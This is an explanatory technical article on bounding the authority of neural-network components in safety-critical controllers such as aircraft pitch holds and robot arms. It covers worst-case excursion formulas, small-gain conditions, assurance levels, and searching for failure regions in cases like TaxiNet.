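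On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor read about 21 degrees too high and MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, but after the first officer took over, the corrections became too short to offset it. All 189 people aboard died. Erroneous MCAS activation also contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, activates once for each genuine high-angle event, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

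The same loophole can appear wherever a controller outputs changes instead of positions, as many learned controllers do. A network allowed to change a chemical reactor's temperature set-point by half a degree every ten minutes can move it by 3 degrees in an hour without any step exceeding its limit. The limiter has to track the total displacement from the operators' chosen set-point, and a reset must not clear that total while the displacement remains.

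## How is a size limit derived from a safety requirement?

An assessor can learn little from a cap of 10 percent of the elevator's travel without knowing how far it lets the nose deviate. Engineers therefore start with the largest deviation the aircraft can tolerate. They calculate the largest deviation that a correction of a given size could cause, and reduce the permitted size until that deviation is tolerable.

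Suppose the safety assessment for the pitch hold allows the network to move the nose at most 2 degrees from the set-point. Suppose also that a constant correction of 25 degrees, the elevator's full travel, would leave the nose 10 degrees off with the baseline controller opposing it. Each percent of travel then causes 0.1 degrees of steady error, so a network limited to 20 percent would cause a steady error of 2 degrees. The limit has to be lower than 20 percent, because the nose overshoots before it settles, and badly timed corrections can make each swing larger than the last.

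### The most harmful signal within a limit

Assume that the aircraft and its baseline controller together behave like a damped spring:

*y*″ + 2ζω*y*′ + ω²*y* = ω²*s*(*t*)

Here *y* is the nose's deviation from the set-point, ω is the natural frequency and ζ is the damping ratio. The term *s*(*t*) represents the network's output as the deviation at which the nose would settle if that output stayed constant. The limiter keeps *s* between −*S* and +*S*, so the network acts as a bounded disturbance whatever it computes.

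In a hardover, *s* jumps to *S* and stays there. The nose swings past *S* to a peak of (1 + *k*)*S*, where *k* = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) is the factor by which each half-swing shrinks. If the network reverses its output at that peak, the nose heads for −*S* from further away and overshoots by more. If it reverses at every peak, the swings grow until each is as large as the last. The final amplitude *A* satisfies *A* = *S* + *k*(*A* + *S*), which gives

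*A* = *S*(1 + *k*)/(1 − *k*) = *S* coth(πζ / (2√(1 − ζ²)))

This signal causes the largest deviation of any signal within the limit. The deviation at any moment is a weighted sum of the network's past outputs, and this signal gives every term in the sum the same sign.

| Damping ratio ζ | Peak after a hardover, as a multiple of *S* | Worst peak, as a multiple of *S* | Largest share of travel that keeps the nose within 2 degrees |
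|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 18 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 14 percent |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 2.19 | 9 percent |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 6.39 | 3 percent |

The same 2-degree requirement therefore allows 4.6 degrees of elevator on a well-damped aircraft and about 0.8 degrees on a poorly damped one. The limit doesn't depend on the natural frequency, which affects only how quickly the swings build up. At ζ = 0.1 and ω = 1 radian per second, a half-swing lasts about 3 seconds, and the motion takes seven half-swings to reach nearly 90 percent of its full size. A pilot or a monitor might well intervene before then, but an applicant who relies on that has to justify the reaction time.

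Testing only hardovers would set the limit dangerously high for the poorly damped aircraft. A hardover at 11.6 percent of travel would pass because it peaks at exactly 2 degrees, but the worst oscillation at the same limit reaches 7.4 degrees.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds for a linear loop that starts at rest, never reaches the ends of the elevator's travel and is subject to no other disturbance. In real flight, each of these conditions sometimes fails.

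Gusts are the easiest to include, because the effects of separate disturbances add up in a linear loop. If gusts alone can move the nose 1.2 degrees, the network has 0.8 degrees left, and its share falls from 18 to 7 percent at ζ = 0.7. A swing left over from an earlier manoeuvre uses up part of the allowance in the same way. Saturation is harder to include, because the calculation assumes that the baseline controller can always move the elevator to oppose the network, and the controller can't do so if the elevator is already at its stop. Engineers have to reserve some elevator travel for the baseline controller or simulate the manoeuvres in which the travel runs out.

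Engineers also have to use the lowest damping found anywhere in the operational design domain. If they assume the damping is 0.15 but it is really 0.1, the limit they choose will allow an excursion of 3 degrees instead of 2.

A baseline controller with an integral term, like the one in Idaho's steam-generator study, eventually cancels a constant input from the network, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. The method still works for any stable linear loop. Engineers can calculate the loop's response to a brief unit pulse from the network, then add up the absolute value of that response over time to get the largest possible peak per unit of network output.

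Research papers commonly treat the network as a disturbance, usually with extra conditions. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) treats a network's correction as a bounded external input to an already stable loop, but requires the network itself to be contracting, so that differences between two starting conditions fade. A limiter bounds the excursion without this requirement. The review *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) gives a related result for a network that compensates for errors in the aircraft model. If the mismatch between the network and the ideal compensation never exceeds ε, the tracking error *e* shrinks whenever *k*₁‖*e*‖ is larger than ε, where *k*₁ is a feedback gain. Using that bound requires establishing how accurate the network is, whereas the limit on a clipped output can be read from a few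 lines of code.

### Sensitivity and the small-gain condition

To determine whether the aircraft will settle, engineers need both a limit on the size of the network's contribution and the network's Lipschitz constant *L*, which measures how sensitive its output is to changes in its input.

Imagine a small disturbance travelling round the loop. A change in pitch alters the network's output by at most *L* times as much. The aircraft and baseline controller turn this into a new change in pitch, multiplied by at most some gain *G*. If

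*L* × *G* < 1

the disturbance shrinks on every trip and dies out. This is the small-gain condition.

In the example, a constant one-degree elevator deflection from the network changes the pitch angle by 0.4 degrees. With ζ = 0.7 there is almost no resonance, so *G* is 0.4, and a network whose only input is the pitch angle may have an *L* of up to 2.5 degrees of elevator per degree of pitch. With ζ = 0.1, resonance raises *G* to about 2, so *L* must stay below 0.5.

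Designers can also use the condition in reverse, to calculate how strong the conventional parts must be. *Neural-ESO* (2026) derives small-gain inequalities for a controller combined with an observer, which estimates quantities that the sensors don't measure. Reducing the network's *L* lowers the gains that the controller and observer need to keep the system stable.

Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a simple upper bound on *L*. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) uses this bound for a residual policy on a humanoid robot, with a training method that keeps the layers' amplification near a chosen value. The proof assumes that training achieved this, so an assessor would want to recalculate the bound from the final weights.

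A loop can fail the condition and still be stable. Suppose the network on the poorly damped aircraft moves the elevator 1 degree against every degree of deviation. *L* × *G* is then about 2, but the loop is stable because the network acts like a slightly stiffer spring. The condition doesn't account for the direction of the network's push or the details of how the network and aircraft interact.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) measures how much precision this simplification loses in a simulated spacecraft docking. A conventional controller set the thrust, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units added a correction, and the thrusters' strength could vary by 5 percent. The researchers calculated upper bounds on how much the craft's motion could change for a given change in outside force. The full analysis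 gave 1.15, while small-gain tests gave between 1.79 and 2.10, depending on how they estimated *L*. An applicant using the small-gain figures would have to assume that the motion could change 56 to 83 percent more than the full analysis allows. But the full analysis becomes impractical for large networks. In a separate test with 50 units per layer, it ran out of memory at 80 layers. An intermediate method that keeps some of the interaction gave docking bounds between 1.23 and 1.48.

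**When the condition fails.** Suppose the network moves the elevator 3 degrees for every degree of deviation, in the direction that increases the deviation. On the well-damped aircraft, *L* × *G* is 1.2, so the network overpowers the baseline controller and the nose drifts away from the set-point. The limiter clips the network's output at 4.6 degrees of elevator, and the drift stops with the nose about 1.8 degrees off. The network has made the set-point unstable, but the excursion stays within 2 degrees because the worst-case formula holds for any *L*.

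A network that reacts to pitch rate can keep the aircraft oscillating even when its output is limited. If it pushes hard in whichever direction the nose is already moving, it cancels the damping, and the swings grow until the limiter clips its output. The output then reverses at every peak, which is the worst signal in the formula. The nose swings between 2 degrees above and 2 degrees below the set-point until somebody disconnects the network. This motion meets a requirement about excursion, but it could still wear out the actuator, fatigue the airframe or lead the pilot into fighting it. The safety requirement therefore needs a separate clause on sustained oscillation, and meeting that clause takes evidence about the network's sensitivity as well as the size of its output.

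### Error budgets for networks that replace an optimiser

When a network computes the whole command, there is no separate correction to limit. If the network imitates a predictive controller whose optimisation runs too slowly, engineers can instead limit how far the network's command may differ from the controller's.

In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) first choose ε, the largest permitted difference between the network's command and the optimiser's. They then design the original predictive controller to tolerate disturbances of up to ε in its commands at every step. If the network's commands stay within ε of the optimiser's, the controller's guarantees of stability and of keeping within its constraints also hold for the network.

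The controller achieves this by keeping its distance from the constraints. An error of ε in the command shifts the next state by at most *L*ᵤε, where *L*ᵤ is the plant's sensitivity to its input. After *n* steps, the predicted and actual states can differ by up to

*L*ᵤε × (*L*ₓⁿ − 1)/(*L*ₓ − 1)

where *L*ₓ is the sensitivity of the next state to the present one. The controller moves its constraints inwards by this amount, which keeps increasing with *n* if *L*ₓ is 1 or more.

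The main example is a simulated chemical reactor in which four concentrations must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The controller adjusts the concentration of one chemical in the feed, and Alsmeier and colleagues set ε at 10 percent of that input's range. With *L*ₓ = 1.11, *L*ᵤ = 0.05 and a small allowance for outside disturbances, the constraints tighten by about 0.05 moles per litre on each side by the ninth step, which removes a quarter of the permitted range. In a second example, a drone with a 30-step horizon loses 31 percent of its altitude range and 37 percent of its velocity range. A larger ε makes the network easier to train, but the system then has to stay further from its limits.

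To establish that the network stays within the budget everywhere, the researchers combine its error on the training points with limits on how fast both controllers can change between them. If the error on every training point is at most ε₀, each state needs a training point within a distance of

δ = (ε − ε₀) / (*L*_optimiser + *L*_network)

For the reactor, the spacing is (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) = 0.006, and covering the feasible states at that spacing took 6.4 million training points. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by about 16 with four inputs and by 256 with eight, so the method suits controllers with few inputs.

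In 16,000 evaluations along simulated runs, the trained network's largest error was 0.00086, well below the allowed 0.05, and it computed a command about 35 times as fast as the optimiser. But the guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. The researchers estimated the optimiser's sensitivity at 10,000 points, so the bound could fail if the optimiser is more sensitive somewhere between them. The guarantee also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth region of the optimiser's behaviour, which spacing alone doesn't ensure. Verifying a network's actual output range is a separate problem.

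Some results describe how the outcome worsens as the network's error grows, rather than setting a fixed error budget. For a class of systems governed by partial differential equations, *Approximate Feedback Linearization for a Nonlinear Hyperbolic PDE Class* (2026) proves that, under small-gain conditions, the distance between the state and its target eventually falls within a bound proportional to the network's error. An assessor could use such a result to calculate how accurate the network must be for the plant to achieve a required accuracy.

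An error budget is harder to enforce in service than an amplitude limit. Clipping the difference between the network's output and the optimiser's would require running the optimiser too, and the network was meant to avoid that computation. The safety argument therefore depends on evidence gathered before the network enters service.

### Residual policies with limited authority

Engineers can't always find a limit that is both safe and useful, although the worked example has one. Research on robot arms in 2026 found a large gap between safe limits and useful ones.

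*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a six-jointed arm with a conventional predictive controller. A disturbance observer estimates outside forces by comparing the expected torques with the applied ones, and a residual policy adds torque to cancel any forces the observer misses.

Their limit varies with the arm's tracking error *x*, a single number that combines errors in joint angle and speed. The baseline controller reduces a measure of cost by at least *c*‖*x*‖² at each step, and a disturbance of size *d* increases it by at most γ*d*. The cost therefore keeps falling if the total disturbance stays below (*c*/γ)‖*x*‖². Kim and colleagues reserve part of this allowance for outside forces and give the rest to the policy:

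largest permitted torque = (*c*/γ)(‖*x*‖² − *r*²)

The policy has no authority when the error is within the radius *r*. Beyond *r*, its authority grows with the error, because the baseline controller then corrects more strongly. The error should shrink towards *r* even if the policy pushes in the worst possible direction.

With the researchers' values of *c* = 9.65, γ = 2.02 and *r* = 0.05, an error of 0.1 permits about 0.04 newton-metres of torque. The policy had to cancel disturbances that reached whole newton-metres. The bound was so cautious because it combined the baseline's weakest correction with the greatest sensitivity to disturbance, although the two rarely occur in the same state, and because it assumed that the policy always pushes in the wrong direction.

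Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. This costs the guarantee a great deal. The radius to which the error provably shrinks becomes

√(*r*² + γ × 3/*c*)

which is about 0.79 instead of 0.05, or sixteen times as large. Within that radius, the analysis promises that the error stays bounded but no longer that it gets smaller. An approving authority would have to decide whether an arm with an error of 0.79 is safe, and the original figure of 0.05 would be irrelevant to that decision.

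Even the stricter guarantee reserves only (*c*/γ)*r*², or 0.012 newton-metres, of the allowance for outside forces. The observer left disturbances far larger than that, and the researchers acknowledge that the error then settles at a radius set by the remaining disturbance. They also took *c* and γ from the 10th and 90th percentiles of simulated data, so the constants don't cover the worst of the recorded states.

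The limiter helped in practice. When the researchers replaced the policy with one that pushed as hard as allowed in the direction of the disturbance, the error grew sharply without the limit and stayed contained with it. On a real arm, the trained policy cut the average tracking error on a circular path from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres. This is good evidence that the loosened limit works on that arm under those disturbances, but for other conditions an assessor has only the much weaker bound.

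Another approach makes the baseline controller strong enough for the limit the designer wants. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) simulates an F-18 fighter recovering from a spin. A learned policy supplies the main command, and a sliding-mode baseline controller corrects it by pushing the error towards zero with at least a fixed minimum strength. The paper's proof requires this minimum strength to exceed the worst mismatch the policy can cause plus the worst outside disturbance. Raising the limit on the policy's output therefore requires strengthening the baseline controller, which then uses up more travel on the control surfaces that the policy also uses.

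The design switches off the sliding-mode correction whenever the attitude errors are below 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, so that the learned policy can act alone. With the correction at zero, the condition in the proof can hold only if mismatch and disturbance are also zero. The proof therefore covers, at most, what happens after the error has left that band. In 1,000 simulated runs from random starting conditions, the final error in the nose's angle to the airflow was mostly within half a degree, but all the policy results came from a single training run.

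Other residual designs assume that the underlying controller is stable. For walking and wheeled robots, Jayasinghe and colleagues assume that the frozen policy can tolerate a range of changes to the robot, which they describe as an empirical operating regime rather than a certified property. Their earlier fault-recovery method capped gain, weights and features, but they did not seek global guarantees, which they considered intractable for complex robots with unknown faults. Both caps limit how much the correction can add, but converting either one into a maximum excursion requires a *G* or a damping ratio for the underlying policy.

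A designer can also replace the fixed limit with a shield that checks each correction and alters any that would stop a measure of error from falling. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) report in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* that such a shield in their earlier work intervened up to about 70 percent of the time on arms with many joints. At that rate, the shield largely determines the arm's behaviour, so tests of the network without the shield would be weak evidence of how the arm behaves with it.

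### How a limiter changes the severity of a failure

The same excursions determine how far a limiter can lower the network's assurance level. Suppose the safety assessment for the pitch hold classifies an excursion of up to 2 degrees as minor and one of more than 8 degrees near the ground as catastrophic. Without a limiter, a faulty network on the well-damped aircraft could move the nose about 11 degrees by the linear calculation, so it would need level A. A limiter at 18 percent keeps the worst excursion within the minor class, so level D is enough.

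The limiter has to meet level A, the level of the original hazard, because if a coding error let the network's full output through, preventing the catastrophic excursion would depend on a level D network alone.

The baseline controller needs the same level, because the 18 percent figure depends on its damping. In the pitch hold, much of that damping comes from the term that uses the measured pitch rate. If the rate sensor fails and the damping drops from 0.7 to 0.1, a network still allowed 18 percent of the travel can swing the nose by nearly 12 degrees. The design must tighten the limit to 3 percent or disconnect the network as soon as it detects the sensor failure. The detection logic becomes part of the safety argument and also needs level A.

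A hardware fault can also stop the limiter from clipping, and the fault stays hidden until the network produces a large output. If this fault occurs once in a million hours and maintenance crews test the limiter every 1,000 hours, the limiter is broken 0.05 percent of the time on average. If the network produced a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours, dangerous outputs would get past a broken limiter about 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, 500 times the permitted rate for a catastrophic condition. Testing before every five-hour flight would reduce this to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, which is still too high.

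That calculation also uses a failure rate for the network, which the nuclear regulators say nobody yet knows how to establish. If the applicant instead assumes that a dangerous output could come at any time, a single broken limiter is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the design violates the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures. A second, independent limiter would solve this if the network's computer could not corrupt either limiter. The floating limiter on NASA's F-15 was separated from the network in this way.

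The harm from a given excursion depends on the phase of flight, so the applicant can either use the tightest limit throughout, which makes the network much less useful, or vary the limit with height and speed. If the limit varies, a false height reading could select the cruise limit during the landing flare, so the height measurement must be as trustworthy as the limiter.

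## How can the conditions in which a network fails be found?

The size limits worked out so far hold whatever the network computes, so they are dependable but tight. On the poorly damped aircraft, the network could have only 3 percent of the elevator's travel. An applicant who wants more has to show that harmful outputs won't occur, or that they occur only in conditions the aircraft can detect and avoid. Both require a search for the conditions in which the network fails.

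Finding the conditions in which a network fails means identifying both the failure region, such as camera images taken in dim light, and the resulting failure condition, such as an aircraft running off the side of a runway.

A network's errors do not always make the system it controls fail. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compares two networks that estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other made large errors further out on the opposite side. Both still steered a simulated aircraft satisfactorily because the conventional controller behind them tolerated the errors. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), by contrast, a series of slight image changes,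 each too weak to matter alone, pushed a simulated aircraft off a taxiway. Engineers therefore have to look for failures in the closed loop and record both the inputs and their effect on the system.

### What a failing network puts out

The output lies between the inputs and the effect. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual engineering definition of a failure mode as a description of how a fault shows itself. Five modes cover most of what can go wrong at a controller's output.

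| Mode | How a network can produce it | What a simple check on the output detects |
|---|---|---|
| Hardover | An input far from the training data drives the output to its limit | An output stuck at the limit |
| Slow drift | Something the network misreads changes gradually, such as a shadow crossing the camera's view | Little, because each step is small |
| Oscillation | The network overcorrects, and the loop feeds the result back to it | Repeated reversals, though every value may be within its limits |
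| Frozen value | A sensor or computer stops updating | No change while the aircraft is moving |
| Plausible wrong value | The network mistakes one thing for another | Nothing |

A network with fixed weights and no memory always gives the same output for the same input, so its output can drift or oscillate only if its input changes. In oscillation, the change comes from the control loop, which feeds the effects of the network's output back into its input. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned flight controller that kept swinging the rudder from side to side, in simulation and in real flight, even when the aircraft's wings were level.

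Wrong but plausible values are the hardest to deal with. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. A range or rate check would not have caught this error, because "helicopter" is an ordinary output. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs might have caught it, if it had flagged the cone as one.

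### Why copies fail together

Aircraft designers usually protect against a part breaking by installing duplicates. If each of two computers breaks once in 10,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, both break in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Duplicating a network doesn't protect against its errors in this way. The copies have the same weights, so the same input causes the same error in both, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it. Giving each copy its own camera helps only if the views differ enough that one copy receives an input outside the region where the network fails.

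Across a fleet, the same afternoon shadow would cause the same error in every aircraft that carries the network. This is the common-cause failure that the nuclear regulators warn about.

Training two different networks helps, but less than their separate error rates suggest. Suppose an aircraft spends 2 percent of its time in fog. Each network gets half of the foggy images wrong and everything else right, so each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together 0.01 percent of the time. But even if they err independently within the fog, both are wrong 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent of the time, which is 50 times as often. In general, if θ is the chance that a network errs in a given condition,

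P(both wrong) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second term disappears only if every condition is equally hard.

He and Schumann compared two networks and found some evidence that different networks can fail in different places. They simulated a patch of dirt on the camera lens and moved it around the image. The first network performed better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain spots, while the second was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. They propose switching to the second network whenever dirt covers one of those spots. However, the study covered only one type of fault and two networks, so an assessor can't use it to determine how often both would fail at once.

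### Describing the domain and checking the data

A search for failures needs a list of conditions to vary, and the operational design domain should supply it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A network estimates the aircraft's offset and angle from the centreline using images from a wing-mounted camera, and a handwritten controller steers. They described each test by six parameters: distance along the runway, starting offset, heading, cloud type, rain and time of day.

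Even six parameters are too many to test exhaustively, because ten levels of each would give a million combinations. NASA's simulated runs on a similar system took about three minutes each, so the full set would occupy one simulator for nearly six years. Testers can instead cover every pair of levels from two different parameters. Each run covers 15 of the 1,500 pairs, and somewhat more than 100 runs can be enough. But covering every pair doesn't guarantee a test in which the aircraft is fast, low and heavy at once. Covering every combination of levels for any three parameters takes at least 1,000 runs.

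Plotting the same parameters can reveal gaps in the training data. When He and Schumann plotted the camera positions in one training set, they saw that every trajectory started at the beginning of the runway and proceeded normally. An aircraft that joined the runway halfway along would be outside the data. Whether this gap matters depends on whether the airport lets aircraft join there.

Most cases are less clear. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on EASA's *MLEAP* project, looking for ways to establish that a dataset is complete and representative. The consortium, whose conclusions are not EASA's, identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. None of the tools it tried could isolate even a few of them. The tools helped structure an assessment, but an expert still had to interpret the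 results.

Coverage checks also can't reveal a parameter that nobody listed. One way to find missing parameters is to start from possible accidents. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted an established hazard analysis to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The analysis identifies which control actions could lead to a loss, and in what circumstances. They applied their version to a drone that navigates and lands by itself, and found possible routes to an accident that standard evaluations can miss. They acknowledge that the method can't give formal guarantees for an arbitrary network.

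### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. A directed search needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. For the pitch hold, which may deviate by 2 degrees at most, the measure could be

ρ = 2 − (largest deviation during the run)

A run with ρ = 0.1 barely passed, and a run with negative ρ failed. An optimiser can then adjust the gusts, speed and weight to lower ρ. Engineers call this falsification, because a single failing run disproves the claim that the system always meets its requirement. A search that finds no failure proves much less, since it may not have tested the conditions that cause one.

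The first failure that a search finds may also be absurdly unlikely. Adaptive stress testing, which Kochenderfer and others developed for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely route to failure. It treats the environment as a player whose aim is to make the controller fail. Julian and colleagues applied it to a small taxiing network that they had built themselves:

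1. The simulator starts with the aircraft on the taxiway.
2. Once a second, the search picks a disturbance *a*, in this case a change to the camera image.
3. The search receives a score of log *p*(*a*) for that step, where *p*(*a*) is the assumed likelihood of the disturbance. Unlikely disturbances cost more.
4. If the aircraft ends up more than 10 metres from the centreline, the run ends as a failure with no further cost. If it reaches the end of the test safely, the search incurs a large penalty, which is larger the further the aircraft was from failing.
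5. Over many runs, reinforcement learning or a tree search finds sequences with better total scores.

Because the logarithms add up, the best total belongs to the failing sequence with the highest overall likelihood.

The network had easily passed ordinary tests. In 400 simulated runs under various clouds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never more than about a metre. The researchers then allowed small changes in the brightness of each of the network's 128 input pixels. To keep the search manageable, they limited it to choosing the size of the change, and a verification tool calculated which pattern of that size would shift the steering most.

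With image changes of up to 2.7 percent of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8 percent it found one that took 26 seconds. At 3.5 percent, steering the aircraft slightly right and then sharply left took it off the taxiway, but pushing it steadily in one direction did not. When the search could choose among six disturbances, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. This resembles the worst signal for the pitch hold, which also reverses in time with the motion. Random image changes of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres, even though the researchers picked the most disruptive of 5,000 at each step.

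The failure that the search reports as "most likely" may not be the most likely one in practice. The assumed likelihood depended only on the size of the change, so a carefully designed pattern counted as no less likely than ordinary camera noise of the same strength, even though a sequence of such patterns is unlikely to occur naturally. The search can also miss more likely failures. It found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148 when it had two disturbances to choose from, but one with a log-likelihood of −250 when it had six, including the original two, so it had missed a much more likely failure that was available to it.

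More recently, researchers have tried to keep the disturbances realistic. Sitorus and colleagues train a policy to steer several ships so that they collide with a ship under test, which has its own collision-avoidance system. Their scoring discourages abrupt changes of course, since the search could otherwise succeed by having ships swerve in ways no real crew would. Suppliers keep the workings of their models hidden, so the policy receives only part of the simulator's state. To compensate, it has a memory of earlier observations. The researchers report that the policy can also work against a different version of the collision-avoidance system. This could be useful in certification, where each retrained network needs a new search.

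### From single failures to a map

An approving authority needs more than one failure, however likely. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to sample all of them in proportion to how often they would occur. If *p*(*x*) is the likelihood of a sequence of disturbances *x*, the target is

*p*(*x* | failure) ∝ *p*(*x*) if *x* causes a failure, and 0 otherwise

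One way to find these conditions is to train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce disturbances. Each round of training consists of simulating the model's disturbances, keeping the runs that came closest to failing, and retraining the model on those runs. This repeats until most of the disturbances it produces cause failures.

Their hardest test was an automatic system that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, with noise on six measurements over 200 time steps. For comparison, they first collected 1,000 failures from 10 million random runs. The diffusion model's failures resembled 98 percent of these, against 0.2 percent for adaptive stress testing. In a simulated moon landing, 91 percent of the runs that adaptive stress testing suggested did fail, but they resembled only 3 percent of the known failures because they repeated one way of crashing.

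This study tested only conventional controllers, so it is evidence about the search methods and not about networks. The map also depends on *p*(*x*), so if the assumed sensor noise is too mild, failures that need strong noise will rarely appear. Engineers can use similar samples to estimate a failure rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) does this by sampling failures more often than they occur and correcting for the oversampling.

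Another approach is to look for the edge of the failure region. NASA's SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) fits a statistical model that takes little compute to the runs completed so far. It uses the model to choose the next run, favouring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe results, and finally describes the boundary with simple geometric shapes. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applies SYSAI to a centreline-tracking system of the same kind as TaxiNet, varying the starting position and heading.

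In their results, the map depends strongly on the requirement. When the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet of the centreline, almost no runs succeeded. At 40 feet about half did, and at 50 feet all did. With the 40-foot limit, runs that started left of the line succeeded much more often than those that started right of it. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m.

He, Yu and colleagues varied the camera's brightness and contrast together in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* and found a curved boundary between safe and failing combinations. An operational design domain usually gives a separate range for each parameter, which with two parameters forms a rectangle. A rectangle over a curved region either includes combinations that fail or excludes some that are safe. *ROBOGATE* (2026) also concentrates its tests near the failure boundary,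 for robot arms, and fits a logistic regression to the results, which gives the probability of failure for any set of parameters. An operator could turn this formula into an operating limit fairly directly, but a simple logistic regression gives a straight boundary and would fit a curved one badly.

All these maps rely on the assumption that failures cluster to fill in the space between tests. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses the same assumption to treat the neighbours of a passed test as less worth trying. The assumption is reasonable for time of day, since a network that fails at 3:00 will probably fail at 3:05. It is riskier for other parameters. The aircraft in Julian and colleagues' study left the taxiway when it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, but stayed on when it crossed elsewhere. The failure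 region along the taxiway is therefore a series of short strips, and tests spaced at the same interval as the dashes could miss every one.

### Tracing errors to causes

Knowing why a network fails is more useful than having a list of failed runs, because the cause indicates where else the network will fail. The TaxiNet study is the clearest published example. Boeing gave the university researchers the system without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they couldn't guess the gaps in the training data in advance.

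They simulated more than 4,000 random 30-second runs. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since the aircraft could start up to 8 metres away and 30 degrees off course, the researchers gave it 10 seconds to get there. It met this requirement in 55.2 percent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent. (These figures don't estimate a failure rate in service, because the starts were deliberately difficult.)

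Plotting the results against each parameter revealed three patterns. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off the runway if it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was puzzling because it worked very well at noon, when the light was brightest.

The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and that clouds made it fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the afternoon failures, they ran clear days with the simulator's shadows on and then off. The failures disappeared with the shadows off. The search could find the shadow's effect because the shadow depended on two of the six parameters, though it wasn't one itself. The researchers also repeated the failing runs with the true position and heading in place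 of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network was at fault and not the steering controller.

Each failure needs this kind of inspection. In one of NASA's plots, an apparent failure at the start of the runway turned out to be an aircraft that had run out of fuel.

Knowing the causes helped Fremont and colleagues to improve the network, although not as simply as one might expect:

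| Training data | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 percent | 9.1 percent |
| New random sample of the domain | 82 percent | 3.9 percent |
| New evenly spread sample | 83 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the runway's start | 86 percent | 0.5 percent |

The new samples were no larger than the original training set, and they removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Giving extra weight to the intersection reduced the failures there but made the network worse along the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers took the network trained on the random sample and trained it further with 20 percent more images. Success rose to 85 percent when the extra images came from the whole domain but fell to 73 percent when they all showed the intersection. Because reducing failures in one region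 can increase them elsewhere, a manufacturer that retrains a network has to map the whole domain again.

### How far a map extends beyond its tests

Even careful testing shows how a network behaves only at the tested points, and its behavior between them has to be guessed. MLEAP examined how much mathematics can add to testing, using three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, which steers drones away from other aircraft. ACAS Xu is the closest of the three to a controller, and its network has only a few numerical inputs.

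The consortium found that, for moderately sized networks, generalisation bounds could be precise enough to support confidence that a network would perform as well in use as on the test set. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. Some measures based on the size of the weights predicted better generalisation for networks that generalised worse.

The findings on robustness are similarly limited, because most properties that engineers can verify with current tools are local, meaning they hold in a small neighbourhood of one input. A few networks have few enough inputs to be checked globally. Statistical tests scale better but can only sample the domain, and field trials give the least confidence. The consortium recommends combining the methods.

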